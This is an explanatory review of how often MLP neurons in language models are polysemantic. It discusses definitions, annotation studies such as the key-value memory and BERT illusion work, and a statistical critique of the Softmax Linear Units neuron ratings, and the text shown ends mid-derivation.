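# How common polysemantic neurons are in the MLP layers of language models

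## What a polysemantic neuron is and what counting them requires

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most such models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Every MLP layer contains hundreds or thousands of units called neurons. A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the names of athletes, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes it harder to describe what a model computes by listing its neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to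 "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases with nothing obvious in common.

How common polysemantic neurons are matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand. Researchers can study a layer one neuron at a time if its neurons are mostly monosemantic, but they need another unit of analysis if most are polysemantic. Any figure for the frequency depends on what counts as a neuron and what counts as a single thing, and neither is obvious.

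### The MLP layer and its neurons

A transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An MLP layer computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the current vector $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{up}}$, which gives a longer vector (the up-projection). It applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the longer vector separately. Then it multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, which restores the original length (the down-projection). Without bias terms and normalisation, this is

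$$h = \phi(xW_{\text{up}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = hW_{\text{down}}.$$

The entries of $h$ are the MLP neurons. The original transformer used ReLU for $\phi$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many later models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) uses a base model in which $x$ has 768 entries and $h$ has 3,072.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the same computation as a sum over neurons. With $u_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $d_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{down}}$,

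$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot u_i)\, d_i.$$

Each neuron has an input pattern $u_i$, an activation that depends on how well $x$ matches the pattern, and an output vector $d_i$ that the layer scales by the activation and adds to the residual stream.

Many newer models use a gated MLP, which has a third matrix:

$$h = \text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\text{up}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = hW_{\text{down}}.$$

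Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is another smooth function similar to ReLU. Shazeer introduced this variant, SwiGLU, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. To offset the extra matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The neurons are again the entries of $h$, after the multiplication and before the down-projection.

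In an ungated layer with ReLU or GELU, a neuron's activation can be large only in the positive direction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that in a gated layer it can also be strongly negative, because the gate's value may be large while the other factor is negative. They also note that flipping the signs of both the up-projection and down-projection weights of a neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged. The sign of an activation is therefore arbitrary, and a researcher who collects only the largest positive activations may be looking at only half of the neuron's behaviour.

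Gurnee and colleagues, like Ferrando and colleagues, use "neuron" only for values just after an elementwise nonlinearity. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, use it more broadly, for the coordinates of the hidden state that a whole transformer layer produces. By the narrower definition, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons, and their largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, has about 524,000.

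### Why one coordinate might mean something

One can describe any vector in many coordinate systems, so it takes an argument to show that these particular coordinates deserve attention one by one. Suppose first that the layer had no nonlinearity and computed only $xW_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. One could then rotate the middle vector with any rotation matrix $R$ and undo the rotation in the next step:

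$$(xW_{\text{up}}R)(R^{-1}W_{\text{down}}) = xW_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}.$$

Every neuron would take a new value, the output would stay the same, and nothing would favour the old coordinates over the new.

The trick fails when there is a nonlinearity in the middle. If two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The results differ because the nonlinearity acts along particular axes, as does the entry-by-entry product in a gated layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

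A privileged basis encourages features (for now, properties of the input that the model represents) to align with neurons during training. Features that share a neuron distort each other because they pass through the same nonlinearity, whereas a feature with its own neuron can vary independently. But other factors can outweigh this one, especially the benefit of representing more features than there are neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore concludes that the nonlinearity makes alignment plausible but does not guarantee it.

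Gurnee and colleagues found some direct evidence that the neuron axes matter in trained models. They tested how well single coordinates could distinguish compound words such as "social security" from phrases that share only one of the two words. The best neurons did better than the best coordinates of the same layer after a random linear mixing. Those neurons were still highly polysemantic, so the neuron basis can be meaningful even if very few neurons are monosemantic.

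Unlike MLP neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream should in theory have no particular meaning, because layers read from it and write to it through full matrices, which could absorb any rotation. In practice, a few coordinates carry values up to 20 times larger than the rest. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the unusually large values disappeared under plain stochastic gradient descent. Models trained with random rotations in the stream performed as well as ordinary ones, so the special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model does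 not need. We should expect coordinates in the residual stream to be polysemantic, and finding that they are is little evidence about MLP neurons.

### Polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues, in the toy-models paper, consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. The first includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second excludes properties that a model represents but people have not discovered. Elhage and colleagues lean towards the third, which they admit is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues choose the second and require that most humans would recognise the property. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not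 a single neuron carries it or anyone has a name for it.

Writers often run together three further terms, which Gurnee and colleagues separate in an appendix:

- Polysemanticity is a fact about a neuron: it responds to two or more unrelated features.
- Distributed representation is a fact about a feature: the model represents it by a combination of neurons, few or many, instead of by one.
- Superposition is a fact about a whole layer: it represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions cannot all be at right angles.

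Studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, and studying a single feature can show that its representation is distributed. Showing superposition requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) states the condition for a layer $i$ as $n_i < m_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of neurons and $m_i$ is the number of output features. The model's specification gives the number of neurons, but the number of features isn't recorded anywhere.

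Two small examples show that a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, or without distributed features. In the first, a layer has two neurons and two features. Feature A produces the activations $(2, 1)$ and feature B produces $(1, 2)$. Both neurons respond to both features, and both features are distributed, but there is no superposition because two features fit in two dimensions. The second example, from Gurnee and colleagues, has 100 neurons, each of which carries one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Every neuron is polysemantic, and there is superposition because 100 neurons carry 200 features. But the features are not distributed, since each uses only one neuron, and the model can use context to distinguish the two features on that neuron.

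Superposition therefore implies polysemanticity, at least on average, since a model with more features than neurons has some neurons with more than one feature. Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, although the main text of Gurnee and colleagues calls it a consequence of superposition while their appendix allows it to occur without. Recent papers still differ on which explanation to put first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents superposition, whereas *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that one can always change the basis. *Softmax Linear Units* has the safest usage, treating polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as a hypothesis about its cause, with chance among the alternatives.

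"Distributed" can be confusing because it also describes an object represented by several neurons that each stand for a single feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a network with one neuron for green and one for square, which represents a green square by activating both. Each feature has its own neuron, so neither neuron is polysemantic. Olah calls this composition and treats it as competing with superposition, because a network whose features combine freely can fit fewer extra features.

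### One concept with many faces

A neuron can respond to things that look different and still be monosemantic. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called such neurons multifaceted in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. In the image classifier they studied, the "grocery store" neuron responded to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop seen from the car park. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons, and contrast it with a polysemantic neuron that fires on dice and poetry.

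The grocery neuron was an output of the classifier, and the people who labelled the training images had already decided that produce and shopfront belong to one class. An MLP neuron in a language model has no such label. Clustering can sort its examples into groups but cannot establish whether the groups share a meaning (Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at ten for each neuron). Gurnee and colleagues concede that the line between faceted and polysemantic neurons is currently subjective.

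### Five choices behind a count

A hypothetical neuron might fire strongly on legal text and weakly on recipes and on Korean. Whether it counts as polysemantic depends on five decisions.

The count depends on the choice of unit. Suppose the neuron sits in a gated layer and activates strongly and positively on legal text, but weakly and negatively on recipes and Korean. If each sign is a separate unit, the neuron counts as one monosemantic unit for law and one polysemantic unit for recipes and Korean. If the whole neuron is the unit, it counts as one polysemantic neuron. A count of residual-stream coordinates would not include this neuron at all, only coordinates to which it and thousands of others contribute.

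**Which text to run through the model.** On a collection of English contracts and news, the neuron looks like a clean detector of legal language. It no longer does when the collection also includes cookbooks and Korean web pages. The same thing happens with real neurons. Gurnee and colleagues first examined their "prime factors" neuron on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens from the same source, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". One clear counterexample is enough to refute monosemanticity, but they hold that it is extremely difficult to prove, because a larger sample can always turn up another rare feature.

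Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on which part of its activation range is examined. The easiest method is to read the top examples, the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly. For the invented neuron these are all legal, so it looks monosemantic. Sampling across the whole range also turns up the recipes and the Korean. Haider and colleagues show something similar for a few selected hidden-state coordinates in a Llama model. For one of them, typical activations went with technology news, while business appeared at higher activations and sport and world affairs at lower ones. But it isn't clear that every weak activation should count. Under superposition, one active feature makes others look slightly active, and the rest of the network may filter out that interference. The Korean might be a second feature or noise, and we can't tell which from the activation level alone.

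Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which inputs are judged unrelated. If a neuron responds to legal text, recipes and Korean, one reader could group statutes and recipes as "formal instructions", since both say what to do, in what order and in what quantities. Only the Korean would then need explaining. Another reader could split legal text into contracts and judgments and call the neuron polysemantic on that basis alone. Haider and colleagues avoid such judgments with a mechanical rule that is easy to repeat: a unit is polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30% for more than one class in a labelled dataset. On film reviews sorted into positive and negative, they found that the two lists of units overlapped by more than 60% in GPT-2. But two lists of that size drawn at random would share 30% of their members, and a unit that responds to film reviews of any kind would appear in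 both, so the rule measures something rather different from a response to unrelated things.

**The count depends on who or what judges the neuron.** If the neuron sometimes fires on Korean, a person who reads Korean may notice that the excerpts are all court notices and group them under law, while someone who doesn't will see only Korean text. A classifier with only the labels "legal" and "not legal" can measure how well the neuron separates the two, but not what else it responds to. The count also depends on how much time the judge has. *Softmax Linear Units* tested whether a human could quickly find a clear hypothesis for a neuron. This succeeded for 35% of neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with a new activation function. The remaining 65% and 40% are not counts of polysemantic neurons, because a rater can also fail when a neuron responds to one thing that the rater does not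 recognise.

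## Early annotation by hand: key-value memories and the BERT illusion

A simple way to judge a neuron is to read the examples that activate it most and describe what they share. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports that Kádár and colleagues did this in 2017 by collecting the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each neuron and identifying the concept by eye.

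Two studies soon applied the method to transformers, and their results are hard to reconcile. In one, annotators found recognisable patterns for every neuron they examined. The other showed that such patterns can be an accident of the text sample. Both used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages are only of historical interest, but anyone who judges neurons from top examples still faces the same problems.

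### Neurons as keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. A neuron's input pattern $u_i$ is the key, and the vector $d_i$ that the neuron adds to the residual stream is the value. In one illustration, the key matches text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and the value makes "while" a likely next word.

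The comparison comes from an earlier design called a neural memory, which weights each value by $p_i \propto \exp(x \cdot u_i)$. Those weights sum to one, so a larger weight on one value leaves less for the others. An MLP layer has no such constraint, and many neurons can fire at once. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits the inventors of the transformer with first pointing out the key-value reading. Geva and colleagues added a test of which texts the keys match.

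### What the annotators found

The model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters. Baevski and Auli had trained it on WikiText-103, which contains over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each MLP layer had 4,096 ReLU neurons, for a total of 65,536. Geva and colleagues randomly sampled 10 neurons from each layer, or 160 in total.

For each of these neurons, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. (A three-word sentence has three prefixes: the first word, the first two words and the whole sentence.) A graduate student in natural language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared, described each pattern and marked the prefixes that fitted it. The student classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word sequence, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. Only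 one student annotated each neuron, so the study can't show how often two annotators would have agreed.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes for a neuron often ended in the same word. One neuron in layer 1 fired on sentences cut off after "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more prominent in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron fired on passages that were all about television shows but shared no obvious wording.

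A test without annotators gave similar evidence. Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from the top examples for 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but this effect was smaller in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there depend less on the final word.

### Several patterns, or several facets?

In this study, one feature can account for several patterns, so an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't necessarily mean that polysemanticity is widespread. For example, the paper prints all 25 prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, and the annotator recorded two patterns for it. Twenty-one prefixes end with the word "press", and four have to do with the press or news. Three of those four also end with "press", so the simplest description is that the neuron detects that word.

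Even the word "press" has several senses in the list. Players press buttons, a company receives bad press and a wrestler performs a "Gorilla press". A reader who counts meanings instead of words could therefore call the neuron polysemantic rather than monosemantic.

Three prefixes fit neither pattern, and two of them end with "switched". Those two are the best candidate for a second, unrelated feature, but a pattern needed at least three prefixes to count. The number of patterns can therefore be higher than the number of features, because two descriptions of one feature count twice, or lower, because a rare feature doesn't count at all. The students did not have to say whether a neuron's patterns were related, so nobody can convert the 3.6 into a share of polysemantic neurons.

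One could try to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic by looking at its effect on the output. If it fires in several contexts but always makes the same words likely, those contexts may be facets of one feature, such as "a unit of time comes next". Geva and colleagues collected some of the evidence for such a test. They multiplied each neuron's value vector by the model's output matrix to rank possible next words, then compared the top-ranked word with the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but too low to show whether most neurons' contexts are facets of one feature. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may not share a coordinate system with the output, in which case the ranking would mean little there.

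In a follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) had annotators label the values themselves, using 160 from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. Annotators read the 30 tokens that each value promoted most and looked for concepts that at least four of those tokens shared. They found 1.5 concepts per value in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. The tasks were too different to compare these figures directly with the earlier 3.6, although the lower numbers would fit a picture in which several contexts lead to one effect. The annotators of values saw tokens without context, and Geva and colleagues believe that they missed many concepts.

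The follow-up also had a control that the first study lacked, in which annotators labelled random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values. In the Wikipedia model, 22.7% of the top tokens for random vectors fitted some concept, against 55.1% for real values. In GPT-2 the figures were 16% and 37%. The values clearly carry real structure, but annotators also found concepts in random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, all of those concepts were groups of names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

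Geva and colleagues argued that three similar prefixes out of 25 would be unlikely in random text. That depends on how common the pattern is. If a topic appears in 1% of sentences, the chance of finding it in at least three of 25 random sentences is about 0.2%. If it appears in 10% of them, as sport or war might in an encyclopedia, the chance is 46%. "Ends with 'substitutes'" is rare enough for the argument to hold, but some of the broad semantic patterns may not be.

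### One unit, three datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found a different reason to distrust top examples that share a clear pattern. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and it learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the sentences of several datasets, one dataset at a time, by the value of a single unit and looked for a pattern among those at the top. For unit 221, the top sentences in each of three datasets seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed with the dataset, so a description based on only one of them would have been misleading.

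Bolukbasi and colleagues also report that weighted sums of several units produced the same illusion. A clear theme among the top-ranked examples is therefore weak evidence that a single unit has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the narrowness of common datasets. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. In an invented example with two coordinates, one dataset contains questions about cooking, near $(3, 0)$, and programming, near $(1, 2)$. Another contains encyclopedia entries about battles, near $(4, 1)$, and rivers, near $(2, 3)$. The first coordinate takes a substantial value on all four topics, but the questions where it is highest are all about cooking and the entries where it is highest are all about battles. Someone who looked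 only at these top sentences would therefore take it for a cooking detector on one dataset and a battle detector on the other. Most other directions would also single out one topic per dataset.

### What carries over to MLP neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the coordinates of a BERT output vector, not MLP neurons. BERT adds a special marker to the start of every text, and its final layer turns that marker into a vector of 768 numbers, which researchers often use to represent the whole text. Calling such coordinates neurons was normal at the time. Sajjad and colleagues define a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component, and give the 768 outputs of a BERT layer as an example.

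These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect one feature per coordinate, so the study gives no evidence about the share of MLP neurons that are polysemantic. One also cannot assume that MLP neurons would do no better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues found, in the compound-word experiment described earlier, that the best MLP neurons outperformed the best coordinates of a random mixture.

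The geometric argument carries over, at least in part. In an ungated layer with ReLU, a neuron's activation depends only on $x \cdot u_i$, which measures how far the residual-stream vector lies along the key's direction, so ranking texts by activation ranks them along that direction. If similar texts lie close together in the residual stream, even a key filled with random numbers could have top examples with a common theme. Annotators found a pattern for every neuron in the Wikipedia model, but this doesn't show that training gave every neuron a meaning. Geva and colleagues did not run a control with random keys, which would have measured how much of the result comes from geometry.

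Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report something close to that control in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Instead of human annotators, a language model writes a description of a neuron from example texts and then predicts whether the neuron fires on other texts. A perfect score is 1. On this measure, training made neurons only a little easier to describe. Neurons in a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.68 in a version with random weights. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.66.

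Ye and colleagues also repeated the hand annotation on a small scale. One of them read the ten top texts for each of 50 neurons in that Gemma layer, without being told which units were neurons and which came from other methods. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, eight responded to broader concepts and 36 showed no clear pattern. The earlier study found a pattern for every neuron, but it used a different model and accepted any pattern shared by at least three of 25 texts, whereas Ye and colleagues wanted a clear pattern overall.

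The 36 are not a count of polysemantic neurons either. The same annotator found no clear pattern in 35 of 50 units from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into simpler parts. Either the autoencoder had failed to separate most of its features or ten texts were too few for the annotator to recognise them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the ratings.

### Choosing the text for an audit

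Geva and colleagues had an unusual advantage because they could search all of their model's training data. For a model trained on a large part of the web, any convenient dataset covers only a fraction of the training data, and a larger one can reveal features that the smaller one missed, as happened with the "prime factors" neuron. Reading only the top examples can also miss features, since some may appear only at weaker activations.

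Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis about a unit on several datasets. Pooling those datasets can hide a second pattern. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 9 on many legal texts and 7 on many recipes. If an annotator pools the two datasets and reads the top ten examples, all ten will be legal texts and the neuron will still look monosemantic. If the annotator ranks each dataset separately, the recipes will show up too.

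Ranking each dataset's texts separately can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting features the neuron may not have. Every dataset has ten top texts, even if the neuron barely fires on any of them, and by the geometric argument those ten may well share a theme. If the neuron's activation reaches 9 on legal texts but only 0.2 on recipes, the recipes are weak evidence of a second feature. Annotators therefore need to see the activation levels next to the texts.

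Sajjad and colleagues describe another approach, which is to generate text that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This can reveal a feature that no available dataset contains, but it is harder for language than for images because one can't change a word by a small amount. Without a check like this, an audit that uses a narrow sample of text will tend to count too many neurons as monosemantic.

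## Blinded human ratings in the Softmax Linear Units study

In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published human ratings of 660 MLP neurons from eleven language models. The raters did not know which model a neuron came from. The largest models had about 50 billion parameters, roughly 200 times as many as the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied.

The study tested whether a new activation function makes neurons easier to understand. Its protocol is much better suited to that comparison than to counting polysemantic neurons.

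### An activation function that favours single neurons

GELU, the usual activation function at the time, multiplies each input $z_i$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on $z_i$. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. With $z = xW_{\text{up}}$ for the vector of inputs to the neurons,

$$\text{SoLU}(z) = z \odot \text{softmax}(z), \qquad \text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

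The softmax makes the neurons of a layer compete, as the values in a neural memory do. Elhage and colleagues give some rounded examples for a layer with four neurons:

$$\text{SoLU}(4,0,0,0) \approx (4,0,0,0), \qquad \text{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) = \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right), \qquad \text{SoLU}(4,1,4,1) \approx (2,0,2,0).$$

A feature that uses a single neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This should make training more likely to give each feature its own neuron. In the third example, strong activations also nearly erase weak ones in the same layer, which matters for the ratings.

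### One or two minutes per neuron

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. In each pair, one model was a standard transformer similar to GPT-3, and the other used SoLU followed by an extra layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the whole vector of activations. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. To separate the effects of the two changes, they drew another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

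Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing the neuron's strongest firings. Shades of red showed how strongly the neuron fired on each token. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. The rater marked the neuron interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, and not interpretable otherwise.

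At that speed, rating 660 neurons takes 11 to 22 hours. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues mention a study of curve detectors in an image model, which took two papers to establish what a handful of neurons do. Elhage and colleagues accepted more errors so that they could rate a larger sample. A rater might settle on a rule that closer inspection would refute, or run out of time before finding a correct one.

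### What 60 neurons can show

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, raters marked about 35% of standard neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between its standard and SoLU counterparts.

A sample of 60 leaves a lot of room for chance. For a result of 35%, the 95% interval extends

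$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

in each direction, so the share that these raters would have marked interpretable in the whole model could plausibly lie anywhere from 23% to 47%. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would take about 350 neurons. Sixty is also less than one neuron per layer in the largest model, which is far too few to compare early and late layers.

The interval for a gap between two models is wider because both samples contribute error. A gap of 25 points in a single pair of models has an interval of about plus or minus 17 points. Pooling the four smaller pairs narrows this to about plus or minus 9 points, so SoLU's advantage in those models is unlikely to be due to chance.

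The 64-layer result is much less clear. If each neuron received one rating, 33% and 42% are 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference of five. The 9-point gap again has an interval of about plus or minus 17 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit and also with the full 25 points. The gain fell by about 16 points, with an interval of plus or minus 19, so the data are also compatible with no fall. Elhage and colleagues may still be right in concluding that SoLU helps less at this size.

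The LayerNorm control is also hard to interpret. A result halfway between 35% and 60% has an interval from about 35% to about 60%, so LayerNorm alone might account for none of the improvement or all of it.

### Correcting for the raters' mistakes

These intervals account for chance in which neurons were sampled, but not for mistaken ratings. The raters applied different standards. One marked about 20% of neurons in standard models as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons. The choice of rater therefore changed the figure for standard models by about 20 percentage points, almost as much as the choice of activation function did.

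Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a standard correction. Applied to neurons, the "disease" is having no single rule that explains the strongest firings, however long one looks. Two error rates then matter:

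- Sensitivity is the share of neurons without a rule that raters mark not interpretable. It is low if raters often see rules that aren't there.
- Specificity is the share of neurons with a rule that raters mark interpretable. It is low if raters often miss the rule.

If the true share of neurons without a rule is $\rho$, raters will mark a share $p$ as not interpretable, where

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \cdot \rho + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \rho).$$

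Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Elhage and colleagues did not investigate the rated neurons at greater length afterward, so the error rates are unknown. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values in such cases. The error rates in the following table are assumptions, and the table only illustrates how much the results depend on them.

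| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share without a rule, standard models (raters marked 65%) | True share without a rule, SoLU models (raters marked 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 64% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 92% | 50% |

To check the first row, suppose 50 of 100 standard neurons have no rule. Raters correctly mark 45 of these as having no rule, but they also miss the rule for 20 of the other 50, so they mark 65 in total. In the third row, raters see false patterns more often, so the true share of neurons with no rule is 92%, not 65%.

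More extreme assumptions can move the estimate for standard models to 0% or 100%. A specificity of 0.35 gives 0%, because raters who miss that many rules would mark 65% of neurons as not interpretable even if every neuron had a rule. A sensitivity of 0.65 gives 100%. The ratings alone therefore can't exclude any value. The correction also magnifies sampling error, from plus or minus 12 points to plus or minus 24 under the assumptions in the first row.

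The first row of the SoLU column implies that every SoLU neuron had a rule, which is hard to believe. Either the raters found more than 60% of the rules in SoLU models, or one of the other assumptions is wrong.

The table assumes that raters were equally accurate for both kinds of model. Blinding prevents raters from favouring SoLU on purpose, but it doesn't make the rules equally easy to find. The observed 35% and 60% could also arise if 30% of neurons in both kinds of model had no rule, sensitivity were 0.9, and raters found the rule for 46% of the remaining standard neurons and 81% of the remaining SoLU neurons. In that case, SoLU would have made rules easier to find but not more common.

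Elhage and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the weak result at 64 layers. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to identify in two minutes. Starting from the second row of the table, a fall in specificity from 0.8 to about 0.55 would reduce the SoLU figure from 60% to 42%. The same fall should reduce the standard model's figure from 35% to about 26%, but raters marked 33%. With only 60 neurons, that difference is well within sampling error, so the explanation remains possible.

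### Why "not interpretable" does not mean "polysemantic"

Even if the error rates were known, the correction would estimate the number of neurons whose strongest firings follow no single rule, not the number of polysemantic neurons.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied all 18,432 MLP neurons of another SoLU model, which had six layers. They wrote a program that takes a neuron's top examples, removes context the neuron does not need, tries substitute words and assembles the results into a graph of token patterns. One neuron fired on many apparently unrelated tokens, but only when they were part of a sequence the text was repeating. A rater who skimmed the highlighted words could easily mark this neuron not interpretable, although "repeated sequence" describes it well.

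Another neuron's graph had three separate pieces, which matched a Dutch phrase, variations on "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase. This neuron is a good candidate for real polysemanticity, and it too would probably fail the 80% test. The label "not interpretable" covers both neurons, as well as any neuron that responds to a single property that people have no name for.

Foote and colleagues also tested their graphs across the whole model. They built each graph from ten of a neuron's top examples and used it to predict where the neuron would fire in ten others. The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The low scores in later layers don't show that polysemanticity increases with depth, because the program matches exact tokens and would score poorly both on a neuron for one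 broad topic with a varied vocabulary and on a neuron for a mixture of topics.

The label "interpretable" is no more reliable as a sign that a neuron is monosemantic, because the 80% rule allows up to a fifth of the strongest firings to be about something else. The "prime factors" neuron of Gurnee and colleagues would have passed on their larger dataset, where its German word fragment accounted for exactly 80% of the 20 strongest activations. If a second feature accounts for a fifth of a neuron's strongest firings and a rater sees a random 20 of those firings, the neuron has a 63% chance of passing.

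Raters also saw few texts in which a neuron did not fire. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on numbers only when they count people. Someone who reads only its top examples could conclude that it detects numbers in general, and only texts with other kinds of number would reveal the mistake. The rater would be wrong about the rule but still right that there is only one. But another neuron might fire on an odd subset of cases that has no good description, and its top examples alone would make it look like a clean detector.

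### What the added LayerNorm brought back

Every SoLU neuron in the ratings came from a model with an extra LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues added it because SoLU alone made models perform like standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. With the extra LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like standard models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so a weak pattern of activations becomes as large as a strong one. For example, inputs of $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ give SoLU activations of about $(1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)$, and inputs a tenth as large give about $(0.11, 0.02, 0.11, 0.02)$. Apart from any learned scaling, LayerNorm turns both into $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. The down-projection therefore receives the same values in both cases, but someone who ranks texts by their SoLU activations will find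 the text with the stronger pattern near the top and may never see the other.

The raters saw the activations before LayerNorm, but the down-projection is applied to the LayerNorm output, so they judged a different quantity from the one that affects the rest of the model.

This also makes the choice of top examples partly arbitrary. Because LayerNorm cancels any overall scale, it cancels the denominator of the softmax:

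$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(z)) = \text{LN}(z \odot e^{z}).$$

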